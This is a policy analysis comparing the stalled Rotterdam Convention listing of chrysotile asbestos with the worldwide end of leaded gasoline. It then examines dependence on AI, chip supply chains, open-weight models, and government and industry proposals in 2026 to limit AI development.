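Annex VIII also largely avoided the problem of countries being outvoted, since no country had to join. Opponents replied that two parallel lists would confuse officials and traders. They also said that a listing affects countries that never agreed to it, because buyers and certification schemes treat listed chemicals as dangerous. One of their examples was the Better Cotton Initiative, which certifies cotton farms.

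Much of the dispute depends on this last claim. If listing only passes on information, a country has little reason to block it or to fear a second list. But if listing lowers demand everywhere, an exporter can lose sales without ever joining Annex VIII, and its objection is serious. The EU pointed repeatedly to its own study of four pesticides, which found that listing had little or no effect on their price or availability. This did not persuade opponents, but they could not systematically prove the damage they feared.

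The two sides also used different measures to judge whether the convention was working. Opponents of Annex VIII pointed to the 54 chemicals already in Annex III. Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that 39 of these came from the original treaty text and the voluntary procedure, so the parties had added the other 15 in the 17 years since. In 2023, the parties added one of the seven chemicals the experts had recommended.

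Requiring consensus can lead to inconsistent decisions. In May 2025, governments agreed to eliminate the insecticide chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. A few days later, many of the same governments failed to agree under the Rotterdam Convention to require exporters to tell importing countries about it.

### Why fenthion got through

The 2025 meeting did list a concentrated form of fenthion, a pesticide that African countries have sprayed to kill quelea, small birds that feed on grain in huge flocks. Chad had proposed the listing. The parties agreed in 2015 that the formulation met the criteria for listing, but a few countries blocked the listing for ten years because they had no good alternative for protecting crops.

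In 2025 nobody objected to listing fenthion. Delegates wondered whether this was because no one had a commercial interest in it any more, but an experienced observer told Allan and colleagues that companies still made it and farmers still used it. The observer suggested that technical help had made the difference, including a recent webinar on other ways to control the birds. Chad and Ghana supported the listing but still asked for more help with alternatives.

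Carbosulfan, another pesticide, got through at the same meeting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives the number of parties that opposed each of the six chemicals that failed in 2023, and its later report, *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), gives the outcome two years later:

| Chemical | Opponents in 2023 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbosulfan | 2 | Listed |
| Fenthion | 2 | Listed |
| Acetochlor | 5 | Not listed |
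| Chrysotile | 6 | Not listed |
| Iprodione | 6 | Not listed |
| Paraquat | 7 | Not listed |

The two successes, fenthion and carbosulfan, had the fewest opponents, as one would expect if each opponent has to change its mind separately. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the countries that had blocked them were users of the chemicals, while producers were responsible for almost all the remaining deadlocks. A government that worries about its harvest may agree to a listing once it has another way to protect its crops, but a substitute won't satisfy a government that wants to keep selling the original.

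The opponents of listing chrysotile include both countries that buy the fibre and countries that export it. India buys it, does not depend on exporting it, and changed its position in 2011. Cheaper asbestos-free roofing might persuade India to support listing again, and perhaps Laos as well. Russia and Kazakhstan would still have a reason to oppose listing, because they mine chrysotile.

### Kazakhstan's proposal and the next meeting

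In 2025, Kazakhstan made its own proposal to end the deadlock. Under it, the parties would treat any agenda item they had not completed after three ordinary meetings as finished and remove it from the agenda. The parties discussed the proposal on 6 May, and Kazakhstan withdrew it.

Kazakhstan's rule would have taken chrysotile off the agenda after 2011. An opponent would have needed to block a listing at only three meetings, and supporters would then have had to find a way to start again. The rule would also have removed fenthion after the third meeting that considered it, in 2019, although the parties reached consensus on listing it at the sixth.

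A rule of this kind would save some time, since delegates now repeat much the same speeches every two years. But raising chrysotile regularly takes little effort and forces opponents to defend their position in public. It also lets supporters act at once if the last opponents ever drop their objections.

Chrysotile is therefore on the agenda for COP13, due in 2027, along with seven other chemicals, including mercury and two entries for the weedkiller paraquat. The parties will also return to whether they may vote when consensus fails, which their rules of procedure have left unsettled since before 2006. Settling this would not help get chrysotile listed, because the convention itself requires consensus for Annex III listings.

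The other reform the parties agreed to in 2025 is modest. It provides online training for new members of the expert committee and more information about how farm standards use the list. Brazil had wanted a permanent committee on the convention's effectiveness, and the EU had opposed creating another body. Better training might improve the experts' recommendations, but the experts had already recommended listing chrysotile in 2005, and the parties accepted their reasoning a year later.

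### What listing would change

If the parties listed chrysotile in 2027, most of the trade could continue, because every party could still choose to import it. India, the largest buyer, and Laos would presumably consent to imports. Several other large buyers, including Indonesia and Vietnam, have opposed listing in the past.

Some countries might never submit an import response. Parties have complained about missing responses since at least 2006, and in 2025 the EU was still urging governments to send them. If a country does not respond, the convention generally lets exporters keep supplying it as long as it already uses the chemical and has taken no action to prohibit it. Most countries that now buy chrysotile meet both conditions.

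Listing would be more useful to a country that wanted to refuse chrysotile but had trouble keeping it out. Russia and Kazakhstan would have to stop their own companies from shipping fibre there, so the country's customs officers would no longer be the only safeguard. Listing would not have protected Sri Lanka in 2017, when it abandoned its restrictions after Russia stopped buying its tea. Russia applied the pressure before Sri Lanka had made a final decision, and a country can give in to such pressure just as easily when it fills in an import response.

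Exporters would also have to label the fibre as hazardous. Solidar Suisse, a Swiss labour charity, and several unions told the 2025 meeting that the industry cites the failure to list chrysotile as a sign that people can use it safely, and as a reason to avoid health labels. Listing would remove that argument, which might help campaigners in disputes like the one over roofing labels in Indonesia. But the required labels would go on the sacks of fibre delivered to factories. National law would still determine whether the finished sheets that roofers handle carry a warning.

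WHO's warnings are already public, and the 2006 decision invited governments to share what they knew without waiting for a listing. Few seem to have done so. The secretariat's chrysotile page lists reports on national rules from only the EU and Switzerland.

Exporting countries have worked hard to block the listing, which suggests that they expect it to harm their interests. They may fear that it would damage the fibre's reputation or make national bans easier to pass. A veto in Geneva may also be an easy way for a government to show support for a mining town. Their opposition is therefore only weak evidence that listing would reduce sales. The EU's study is also weak evidence that it wouldn't, because it covered four pesticides, which may be a poor guide to what would happen with a building material.

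TEL is a closer comparison. The parties accepted it for prior informed consent in 2004, but Innospec kept supplying Iraq for years afterward, and the last country to stop using it, Algeria, did so only in 2021. The listing may have discouraged some other buyers, but it did not stop sales to governments that still wanted the additive. A consent rule also cannot do much when the supplier is bribing the officials who decide what to buy.

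## Why leaded gasoline ended and chrysotile did not

Governments began restricting the two products at about the same time, so a later start does not explain why chrysotile has lasted longer. Kazan-Allen's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions* dates Denmark's ban on asbestos insulation to 1972, within a year or so of the first German and Japanese limits on lead in gasoline. In 1983, Iceland became the first country to ban asbestos, three years before Japan finished removing lead from its gasoline.

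The products differ in at least seven other ways that might explain the outcome:

| | Leaded gasoline | Chrysotile |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | One major maker of TEL by 2001 | Four countries and a handful of mining companies |
| Who has to switch | Refineries and fuel importers | Cement-sheet factories, builders and householders |
| Extra cost of the substitute | About 2 US cents a litre or less | About 10 to 15 percent on the cost of making a roofing sheet |
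| Technology that forced a change | Catalytic converters, which lead ruins | None |
| Time before benefits show | A few years, in blood tests | Decades, in cancer deaths |
| Jobs tied to one town | Few: Octel had 1,118 employees in Britain at the end of 1998 | Many: the mines at Asbest, Yasny, Zhitikara and Minaçu |
| International instrument | A voluntary partnership, European rules, and prior informed consent for TEL from 2004 | European rules; a few countries block listing under the Rotterdam Convention |

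### Few producers and many builders

Concentrated supply does not by itself explain why leaded gasoline ended. One company made most of the world's TEL, but chrysotile supply is also concentrated, with only four countries mining it on a large scale, and people still use it.

Having few producers may be more a result of decline than a cause of it. In the mid-1970s, about 25 countries mined asbestos and 85 made products from it (Nishikawa, Takahashi and colleagues, 2008, *Recent Mortality from Pleural Mesothelioma, Historical Patterns of Asbestos Use*). By 2013, there were six producers and 25 users (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018, *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans*). Most mines closed as they lost customers, and the surviving mines supplied the remaining buyers. Octel also came to dominate a shrinking market, the one for lead additives, and Britain never used that dominance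 to cut off the supply.

A bigger factor is how much the companies that have to switch stand to lose. A refinery that stops adding lead still sells gasoline, so ExxonMobil could support the phase-out at little cost. EPA's evaluators concluded that most of those involved had much to gain and little to lose. They advised anyone planning a similar partnership to ask first whether powerful, organised opponents could stop it. Octel opposed the end of leaded gasoline, but the oil companies were far larger. A chrysotile mine has nothing else to sell, and no larger industry profits from its closure.

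A country's gasoline also comes from only a few refiners and importers, which made the switch easier. UNEP's *Progress in Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* (2002) collects answers from 62 governments. Belize had one main importer and went unleaded in August 1996 through import licences, without passing a law. Pakistan's three refineries switched between October 2001 and July 2002 because the government asked them to. Only one of Egypt's nine refineries still added lead, and the leaded share of its gasoline fell from 83.8 percent in 1995 to 8.4 percent in 2001.

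But Algeria had few refineries and was still slow to end leaded gasoline. And 72 countries and territories have banned asbestos despite the large number of builders using it, since customs officers can turn back fibre at a port just as they can turn back fuel.

The number of parties involved matters most where a government does little. The Bahamas stopped using leaded gasoline mainly because the United States had stopped, and Nauru has imported only unleaded since 1999 because unleaded was cheaper. A passive country buys whatever its usual suppliers sell. Gasoline suppliers came to sell unleaded, but in much of Asia the ordinary cheap roof is still a chrysotile sheet.

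### Cost and the catalytic converter

The World Bank estimated that removing lead could cost about two cents a litre and expected the cost to fall over time (Oil & Gas Journal, *World Bank urges lead phaseout*). In the United States, unleaded regular cost 2.1 cents a litre more than leaded from 1982 to 1985, or about 7 percent, but only 0.3 cents more in 1990, according to Probe International (2011), a Canadian environmental group. The North American premium was about half what Canadian economists had forecast.

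Unleaded gasoline initially cost drivers 7 percent more than leaded, and replacing chrysotile with other fibres adds 10 to 15 percent to the cost of making a roofing sheet. One is a retail price and the other a factory cost, but the increases are similar enough that the initial cost of switching explains little of the difference in outcomes. The later fall in price probably explains more, because unleaded gasoline soon cost drivers hardly anything extra. Makers of asbestos-free sheet have less opportunity to cut costs in countries where chrysotile is legal, because they sell less there.

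Giving up chrysotile seems to cost a country little overall. Allen and colleagues compared economic growth in countries with and without asbestos bans and found no significant effect. They warn that their test could easily miss severe local economic harm, because asbestos was a tiny part of most economies. In Italy, all mining and utilities made up only 3 percent of output before the ban.

The catalytic converter is the best single explanation for why unleaded gasoline became the world's standard fuel. Lead stops converters from working, which gave carmakers a commercial reason to want it gone. In December 2002, their joint fuel standard, the World-Wide Fuel Charter, called for removing lead from gasoline everywhere, according to EPA. Builders have no similar reason to want chrysotile gone, because asbestos in a roof doesn't stop anything else they want to buy from working.

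But converters were not essential in every country. Sub-Saharan Africa gave up leaded gasoline by the end of 2005, although many cars in poorer countries had no converter. African governments benefited from converters indirectly, by buying fuel that refineries had first made for cars with them. A product can also fade without such a technology, as asbestos did in the United States.

### Visible harm, mining jobs and treaties

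A government that removes lead from gasoline can soon show that it was right to do so. Blood lead levels fell by 90 percent or more after the switch to unleaded, particularly in cities, according to UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits*.

Asbestos bans take much longer to show results. Nishikawa and colleagues compared trends in mesothelioma deaths in 31 countries from 1996 to 2005 with earlier changes in asbestos use. Changes in use between 1970 and 1985, about 22 years before the deaths, predicted the trends best and accounted for nearly half the variation between countries. The researchers suspected that even this gap captured only the early effects.

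The delay between exposure and disease appears to hold back bans, since many governments seem to have acted only after recording deaths in their own countries. *Must countries shoulder the burden of mesothelioma to ban asbestos?* (Chimed-Ochir, Rath and colleagues, 2022) covered 198 countries. The odds of a ban were 14 times higher in countries that had identified mesothelioma in their death records (confidence interval 5 to 38). Each additional yearly mesothelioma death per million people was associated with 26 percent higher odds of a ban.

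Other factors must explain part of that link, because a country whose hospitals can recognise a rare cancer is probably also richer and better governed. But the lack of records is still a problem. *Burden of Mesothelioma Deaths by National Income Category* finds that reliable data are scarce in upper-middle-income countries and absent in poorer ones, where much of today's chrysotile goes.

Mining jobs help explain why Canada, Brazil, Russia and Kazakhstan defended chrysotile, but they do not explain the objections of India, which mainly buys it. The economic harm from closing a mine is also unclear. After Quebec's last mines closed, employment dropped from 156,000 to 147,000 in one of the two mining regions and from 226,000 to about 219,000 in the other, then recovered within two years. The mines had only a few hundred workers by then, so their closure cannot have caused most of the combined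 drop of about 16,000 jobs, which Allen and colleagues treat as a temporary local loss. The figures are therefore of little use for predicting what would happen to Asbest or Minaçu if their mines closed.

Treaties are not the main reason the two outcomes differed. Leaded gasoline ended without a binding global ban. In 1998, European countries signed a regional agreement, the Aarhus Protocol, which limited lead in gasoline to 0.013 grams per litre. It needed 16 ratifications to take effect and had 13 in December 2002, almost three years after the European Union (EU) had banned leaded gasoline under its own law. The EU also used its own law to end asbestos use in all 25 member states in 2005. More than 40 other countries and territories have banned asbestos, although the Rotterdam Convention still does not list chrysotile after a long fight in Geneva. Vetoes of the listing make trade easier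 for exporters, but they cannot be the main reason countries keep buying chrysotile.

A combination of causes best explains the two cases. Carmakers needed unleaded gasoline, and oil companies could sell it without losing money. Refineries around the world therefore learned to make it, and even countries that had done little to phase out lead could buy it. No larger industry pushed to end the use of chrysotile. Most countries that banned it had to overrule people who would lose money, for a benefit that few voters would notice.

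### Evidence from many countries

Comparing two products that differ in seven ways cannot show which difference mattered most. Anyone who already knows that leaded gasoline ended can find a plausible reason in almost every row of the table. The possible causes also tended to occur together. Rich countries tended to have catalytic converters, modern refineries, good cancer records and lawsuits by sick workers, and many had little or no asbestos mining left to protect. Timing may also explain part of the contrast, since chrysotile could still disappear within a few decades.

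Studies that follow one product through many countries avoid some of these problems. Allen and colleagues measured how long countries took to cut asbestos use to a quarter of its peak. In Britain, use peaked in 1960 and took 25 years to fall that far. In Hungary it peaked in 1980 and took 14 years, and in Chile it peaked in 1995 and took four.

Examples like these can mislead because they leave out countries that peaked late and still use asbestos, which have no finishing time. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that also included 11 countries that had not yet made the target cut in use. For each year later that a country's use peaked, its chance of reaching the target in any given year was about 4 percent higher. A peak 20 years later multiplies that chance by about 2.3 (e^(0.041 × 20)), with a margin of error from 1.1 to 4.6.

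Countries that started phasing out leaded gasoline late usually finished faster, often by making one very large cut in lead content within two years. The United States took 21 years to go from its first limit to a ban for road vehicles, while Pakistan took nine months. Late starters could buy equipment and copy rules that earlier countries had spent years developing.

Some countries have been slow to restrict asbestos. Taiwan had mined and processed it since the Japanese colonial period but did not try to control it until the early 1980s, and its total ban came only in 2018, according to *Transnational Dynamics Amid Poor Regulations* (2017). Mongolia has not completely banned asbestos and still uses it in power plants, construction and railways, according to Damiran and Frank's *Mongolia* (2023).

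Bans probably speed up a decline that has already begun. Nishikawa and colleagues found that asbestos use had started to fall before the first national bans. Countries that banned it early cut their use per person almost to zero between 1983 and 1995, while use in countries without bans fell by about 60 percent. From 1996 to 2003, use fell by roughly three-quarters in countries that adopted bans during or soon after those years, and by a third in countries without bans. Some of the difference must arise because a government can ban a product more easily when few people still want it.

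Countries that ratify related treaties also tend to ban asbestos faster. Lin, Chien and colleagues, in *Implementation of National Policies for a Total Asbestos Ban*, followed 99 countries from 1989 to 2018. Countries that had ratified both the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the International Labour Organization's convention on asbestos at work took an average of 8.9 years to ban asbestos, compared with 16.9 years for the rest. After the researchers adjusted for how effective each government was, countries that had ratified both were 42 times as likely as the rest to ban asbestos at any given time.

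That number is far too uncertain to take literally, with a margin of error from 4.5 to 383. Governments that already planned to give up asbestos were also more likely to ratify, so the treaties may not have caused the bans. The labour convention does not itself require a ban on chrysotile.

### Three kinds of holdout

Some governments wanted to end leaded gasoline but lacked the means. EPA wrote in a guide for foreign officials that many governments had already decided to remove the lead but did not know how. They were unsure about the alternatives, the costs, and the effects on refineries and cars. Technical help and small amounts of money worked well for such governments, including in much of sub-Saharan Africa. Algeria could pay for its own refinery work and switched once Sonatrach could make enough unleaded fuel.

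Help achieved much less where the state was weak or at war. Although the technology to do without lead was already available, Yemen was still one of the last countries using leaded gasoline when its Social Fund for Development (2012), a public development agency, called for political commitment and greater public awareness.

Other governments protected an exporter. Canada did so until 2012, the Brazilian state of Goiás has done so since 2019, and Russia and Kazakhstan still do. Zimbabwe may have a similar interest, since Flanagan reports that it may have been extracting asbestos from old mining waste. Cheaper roofing fibre would not persuade these governments to stop protecting exports. Canada changed its position after its mines had lost most of their business. Lawsuits have worked more slowly in Brazil, where labour prosecutors challenged Goiás's export law soon after it passed in 2019,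 but the Supreme Federal Court did not strike it down until September 2026. Prosecutors punished Innospec for bribery, but this did not end its sales of TEL. Neither lost markets nor lawsuits have yet changed Russia's or Kazakhstan's position, although Russia's mines have lost business since 2019.

A third group of governments saw no serious harm. Before the Dakar conference, few officials in parts of Africa worried about leaded gasoline, and blood tests in Ghana and Kenya helped change that. There is no equally quick test for asbestos. Malaysia has recorded few cases of asbestos disease, and Damiran and Frank found little data on either asbestos use or disease in Mongolia. Money for new factories does not persuade a government that sees nothing wrong with the old product, and the threat of losing foreign markets does not affect a country that exports no chrysotile. These governments need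 evidence from their own hospitals, which may arrive only after another generation of builders has been exposed to asbestos dust.

Governments' public statements are a poor guide to which of these motives matters most. Russia denies that there is evidence of harm, but it also has mines to protect. Changes of position are more informative. Canada dropped its opposition to listing ten days after Quebec's election, and the medical evidence had not changed in between.

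## Who supplies AI, who relies on it, and which governments resist limits

A government that wanted to phase out AI would first have to decide whether to stop companies from developing stronger AI, stop them from selling it, or stop people from using it. Doing one would not automatically achieve the others. If every laboratory stopped training new models, people could keep using the current ones for years. If OpenAI closed ChatGPT, its customers could move to a competitor. A country could also keep AI out of its own hospitals and ministries while its companies developed it for export, much as Britain kept exporting TEL, the lead additive for gasoline.

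A government can ban one AI product and still use AI. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) notes that China, Russia and North Korea had already banned ChatGPT when Italy's privacy regulator blocked it on 1 April 2023. But Chinese companies were developing their own chatbots, and China did not intend to do without the technology.

### What counts as dependence

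People, firms or governments depend on AI when they cannot stop using it without a large loss, because it has replaced skills, staff or procedures. A translator who checks her drafts with a chatbot every day, but could do the job as well without it, does not depend on it, since she would lose only some convenience by stopping. A clinic that has dismissed its typists and forgotten how it used to keep records depends on its transcription software, even if the software runs for only an hour a day.

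Researchers could measure dependence by taking AI away and recording how far output falls, and for how long. They could also test whether people who have used AI do worse without it than similar people who never had it. Finally, they could count the services that have no staff, paper forms or older software that could take over from AI.

The first two measures can give very different results. Suppose a worker writes 10 reports a week before getting AI, 13 with it, and 9 after losing it. Of the four-report drop, three are the gain from AI, which anyone loses by stopping, and one comes from lost skill. Studies of outages usually measure the whole drop, while an experiment with a comparison group that never had AI can isolate the part caused by lost skill.

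### How many people and firms use AI

The US Census Bureau found that 22 percent of American businesses used AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since the start of the year (Tran, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*). The bureau's definition includes voice recognition and other machine learning that companies have used for a decade or more, so not all of these businesses have adopted chatbots.

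Other surveys give much higher figures because they cover different groups. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, but 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work, and a survey of senior business leaders produced a figure of 78 percent. The Census figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size. When Census researchers weighted firms by number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18 to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Workers also sometimes use AI that their employer has never formally adopted.

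OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people in the world. The figure is the company's own, and someone who asked for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who works with ChatGPT all day.

Most firms that use AI still use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 percent used it only to help people with tasks. Only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it. A firm that still employs the people who used to do the work can usually go back to doing it without AI. But firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to have cut jobs, so dependence could grow as AI spreads within firms.

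Tran reports that businesses in Montana and North Dakota predicted that AI use in their states would fall over the following six months, because more of them doubted they would still be using it.

### When people lose access

Italy's block on ChatGPT was an early test of a national halt. Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change in the other two over the same days, so anything that affected all three countries equally would cancel out. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points over the first two business days, about half the average of 2.4 percent.

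The estimate of one half is very rough, as its standard error of 0.5 percentage points is compatible with a fall of anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear change in these users' total activity or among users who listed no organisation, and they could no longer detect a drop in releases from the third business day. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), other researchers who studied the same ban found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, but reported that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT.

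Many Italians seem to have got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply, as did use of Tor, an anonymous browsing network. Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers probably lost time setting up these tools. If so, they measured the disruption from evading a ban rather than from obeying one. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people could have forgotten how to work without it.

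Outages provide more recent evidence. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers from 2025 and 2026 and looked at what happened to automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum records when new trading programs are released and when existing ones trade, so Wu could separate building the programs from running them. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67 percent of normal. It was 66 percent two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running traded as usual.

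These traders apparently need AI to write their trading programs but not to run them, because a chatbot takes several seconds to answer and a trading program has to act in milliseconds. The rebound suggests the outage only delayed much of the work. However, the blockchain does not record who was using AI, and people who write trading programs are an unusual group.

Wu also cites a study of customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When it went down, they kept working at their new, faster pace. They seem to have learned from the assistant rather than lost skills.

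The American computer failures of November 2026 disrupted banks, more than 18,000 flights and hundreds of millions of Microsoft users, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Cybersecurity experts thought companies had caused them by rushing to repair software weaknesses that AI tools had made easier to find. The failures are not evidence of dependence on AI, because they hit ordinary computer systems and nobody had to do without AI in particular.

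For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. The participants postponed tasks, accepted rougher writing and underestimated how long their work would take. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Some participants also found that they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

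Oh and colleagues chose ten people who already depended on chatbots, six of them students. The participants averaged 24 on a questionnaire scored from 6 to 36. Their diaries describe what dependence is like but can't be used to estimate how common it is. Several participants also worried about falling behind others who kept using AI, and one said his professor now told him to use a chatbot to get paperwork over with. A person who gives up AI alone may therefore be at a greater disadvantage than one who gives it up together with everyone else in the office.

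### What happens to skills

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with a chatbot next to them that already had the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and they had to solve three more problems alone. A second group did all 15 without AI. The other two trials were similar, except that one used reading comprehension. These are the results for the final three problems:

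| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could solve three by copying from the chatbot. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants. In the repeat, everyone took a short test before getting any help, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in the repeat was also small enough to be due to chance.

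In the repeated trial, people who mostly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had AI. Both groups of chatbot users chose how to use it, so they may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with logic puzzles, where participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes that assistants that leave people some of the thinking may preserve learning, but that it is harder for their users to do better than people who never had AI.

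Ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot can hardly make adults forget the fractions they learned at school. The participants more likely missed a little practice and lost patience when the help ended, especially since their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with years of daily use.

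The best-known evidence from real work that AI may erode skill comes from colonoscopy. After their clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. This would be a serious loss of skill if AI caused it, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the average number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial found that this type of AI did not help doctors detect more growths.

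Beginners may never learn to do a task that AI does for them. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it, and they did not finish significantly faster. Beginners failing to learn could matter more than experienced workers losing their skills, because a profession can return to working without AI only if someone still knows how.

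None of these studies involved removing AI from a whole company, hospital or ministry, and nobody seems to have counted the services that could no longer run without it. There is good evidence that many people use AI, but the evidence that a country would struggle to give it up is mostly indirect and comes from short experiments and a few unusual groups of workers. Models have also improved so fast that a finding from 2023 is weak evidence about someone who has since handed most of a job to AI.

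### Chips, laboratories and published models

AI companies need specialised chips to train and run their models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make.

The United States uses its position in this supply chain to hold back China. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy, and only with a licence. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power.

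President Donald Trump himself described the weakness of refusing to sell chips to China when he told reporters that China would then make its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He wants to keep AI production in the United States and has shown no interest in reducing it.

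The chips go to fairly few developers. The leading American ones include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best known in China. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, meaning the models run in data centres the companies control and customers reach them over the internet. The companies can therefore cut off a customer, or a whole country, at any time.

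Other developers, including many Chinese ones, publish open-weight models. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to calculate answers. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the published file and then run the model offline. The developer cannot recall the copies, which still work if the developer goes bankrupt. Refineries needed regular deliveries of TEL because they used it up, but answering questions does not use up a model.

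Anyone with a copy of a model still needs electricity and chips to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least eight of them (1,000 ÷ 141 = 7.1), which fit into one server. Few households could afford such a server, but many companies, universities and ministries could, and smaller models run on a laptop. Chips eventually fail, so a worldwide halt to chip sales would end the use of these models too, but only over many years.

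Edwards and Emberson, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. If every closed service shut down, users with enough hardware could still run models roughly as capable as the best ones had been a few months earlier. The real gap may be wider, because a model that does well on standard tests can still be worse at long or unusual tasks. Developers could stop publishing new open-weight models, but that would not remove the copies people already have.

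### What governments and companies want to limit

The main measures and proposals of late 2026 affect different things:

| Measure or proposal | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| White House accord with six companies | Development |
| US–China dialogue | Development, mainly testing and accidents |
| Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI | Use by armed forces |
| American chip controls | Sales to China |
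| European Union's AI Act | Development, sale and some uses |
| AI executives' calls to slow down | Development |
| Call in Congress for a pause | Development |

Trump has been the most prominent opponent of limits. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In China in November, he rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI but called for careful oversight of what he described as its few bad elements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI.

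The White House accord of 29 September fits this view. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials met the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These steps could make the models safer, but a company that misses the dates faces no legal penalty under the accord.

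The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Before the November meeting, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they would go on competing (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

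On 20 November, after the meeting, Trump announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ. Bessent said the same day that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The rule would still let both armies use as much AI as they like, provided that a person is involved.

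The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It also allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as National Law Review reported that month.

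Some of the people building AI want to slow its development. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry and governments to coordinate the pace of progress. On 22 November, according to VOA, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI far more capable than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". These warnings are worth taking seriously, partly because both men profit from AI. But a coordinated slowdown could also suit companies that are already ahead, and neither man proposed that customers stop using his company's models.

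Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. That may make regulation more likely, though Ansari is asking for much more than most politicians have proposed, and Trump could veto a bill.

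Some American states are paying for people to use more AI. South Dakota gives businesses grants for AI training and had received 40 applications by the end of July 2026, mostly for basic courses, Tran reports. Montana is funding similar training at rural hospitals and clinics, where managers hope AI can take over paperwork from overworked staff.

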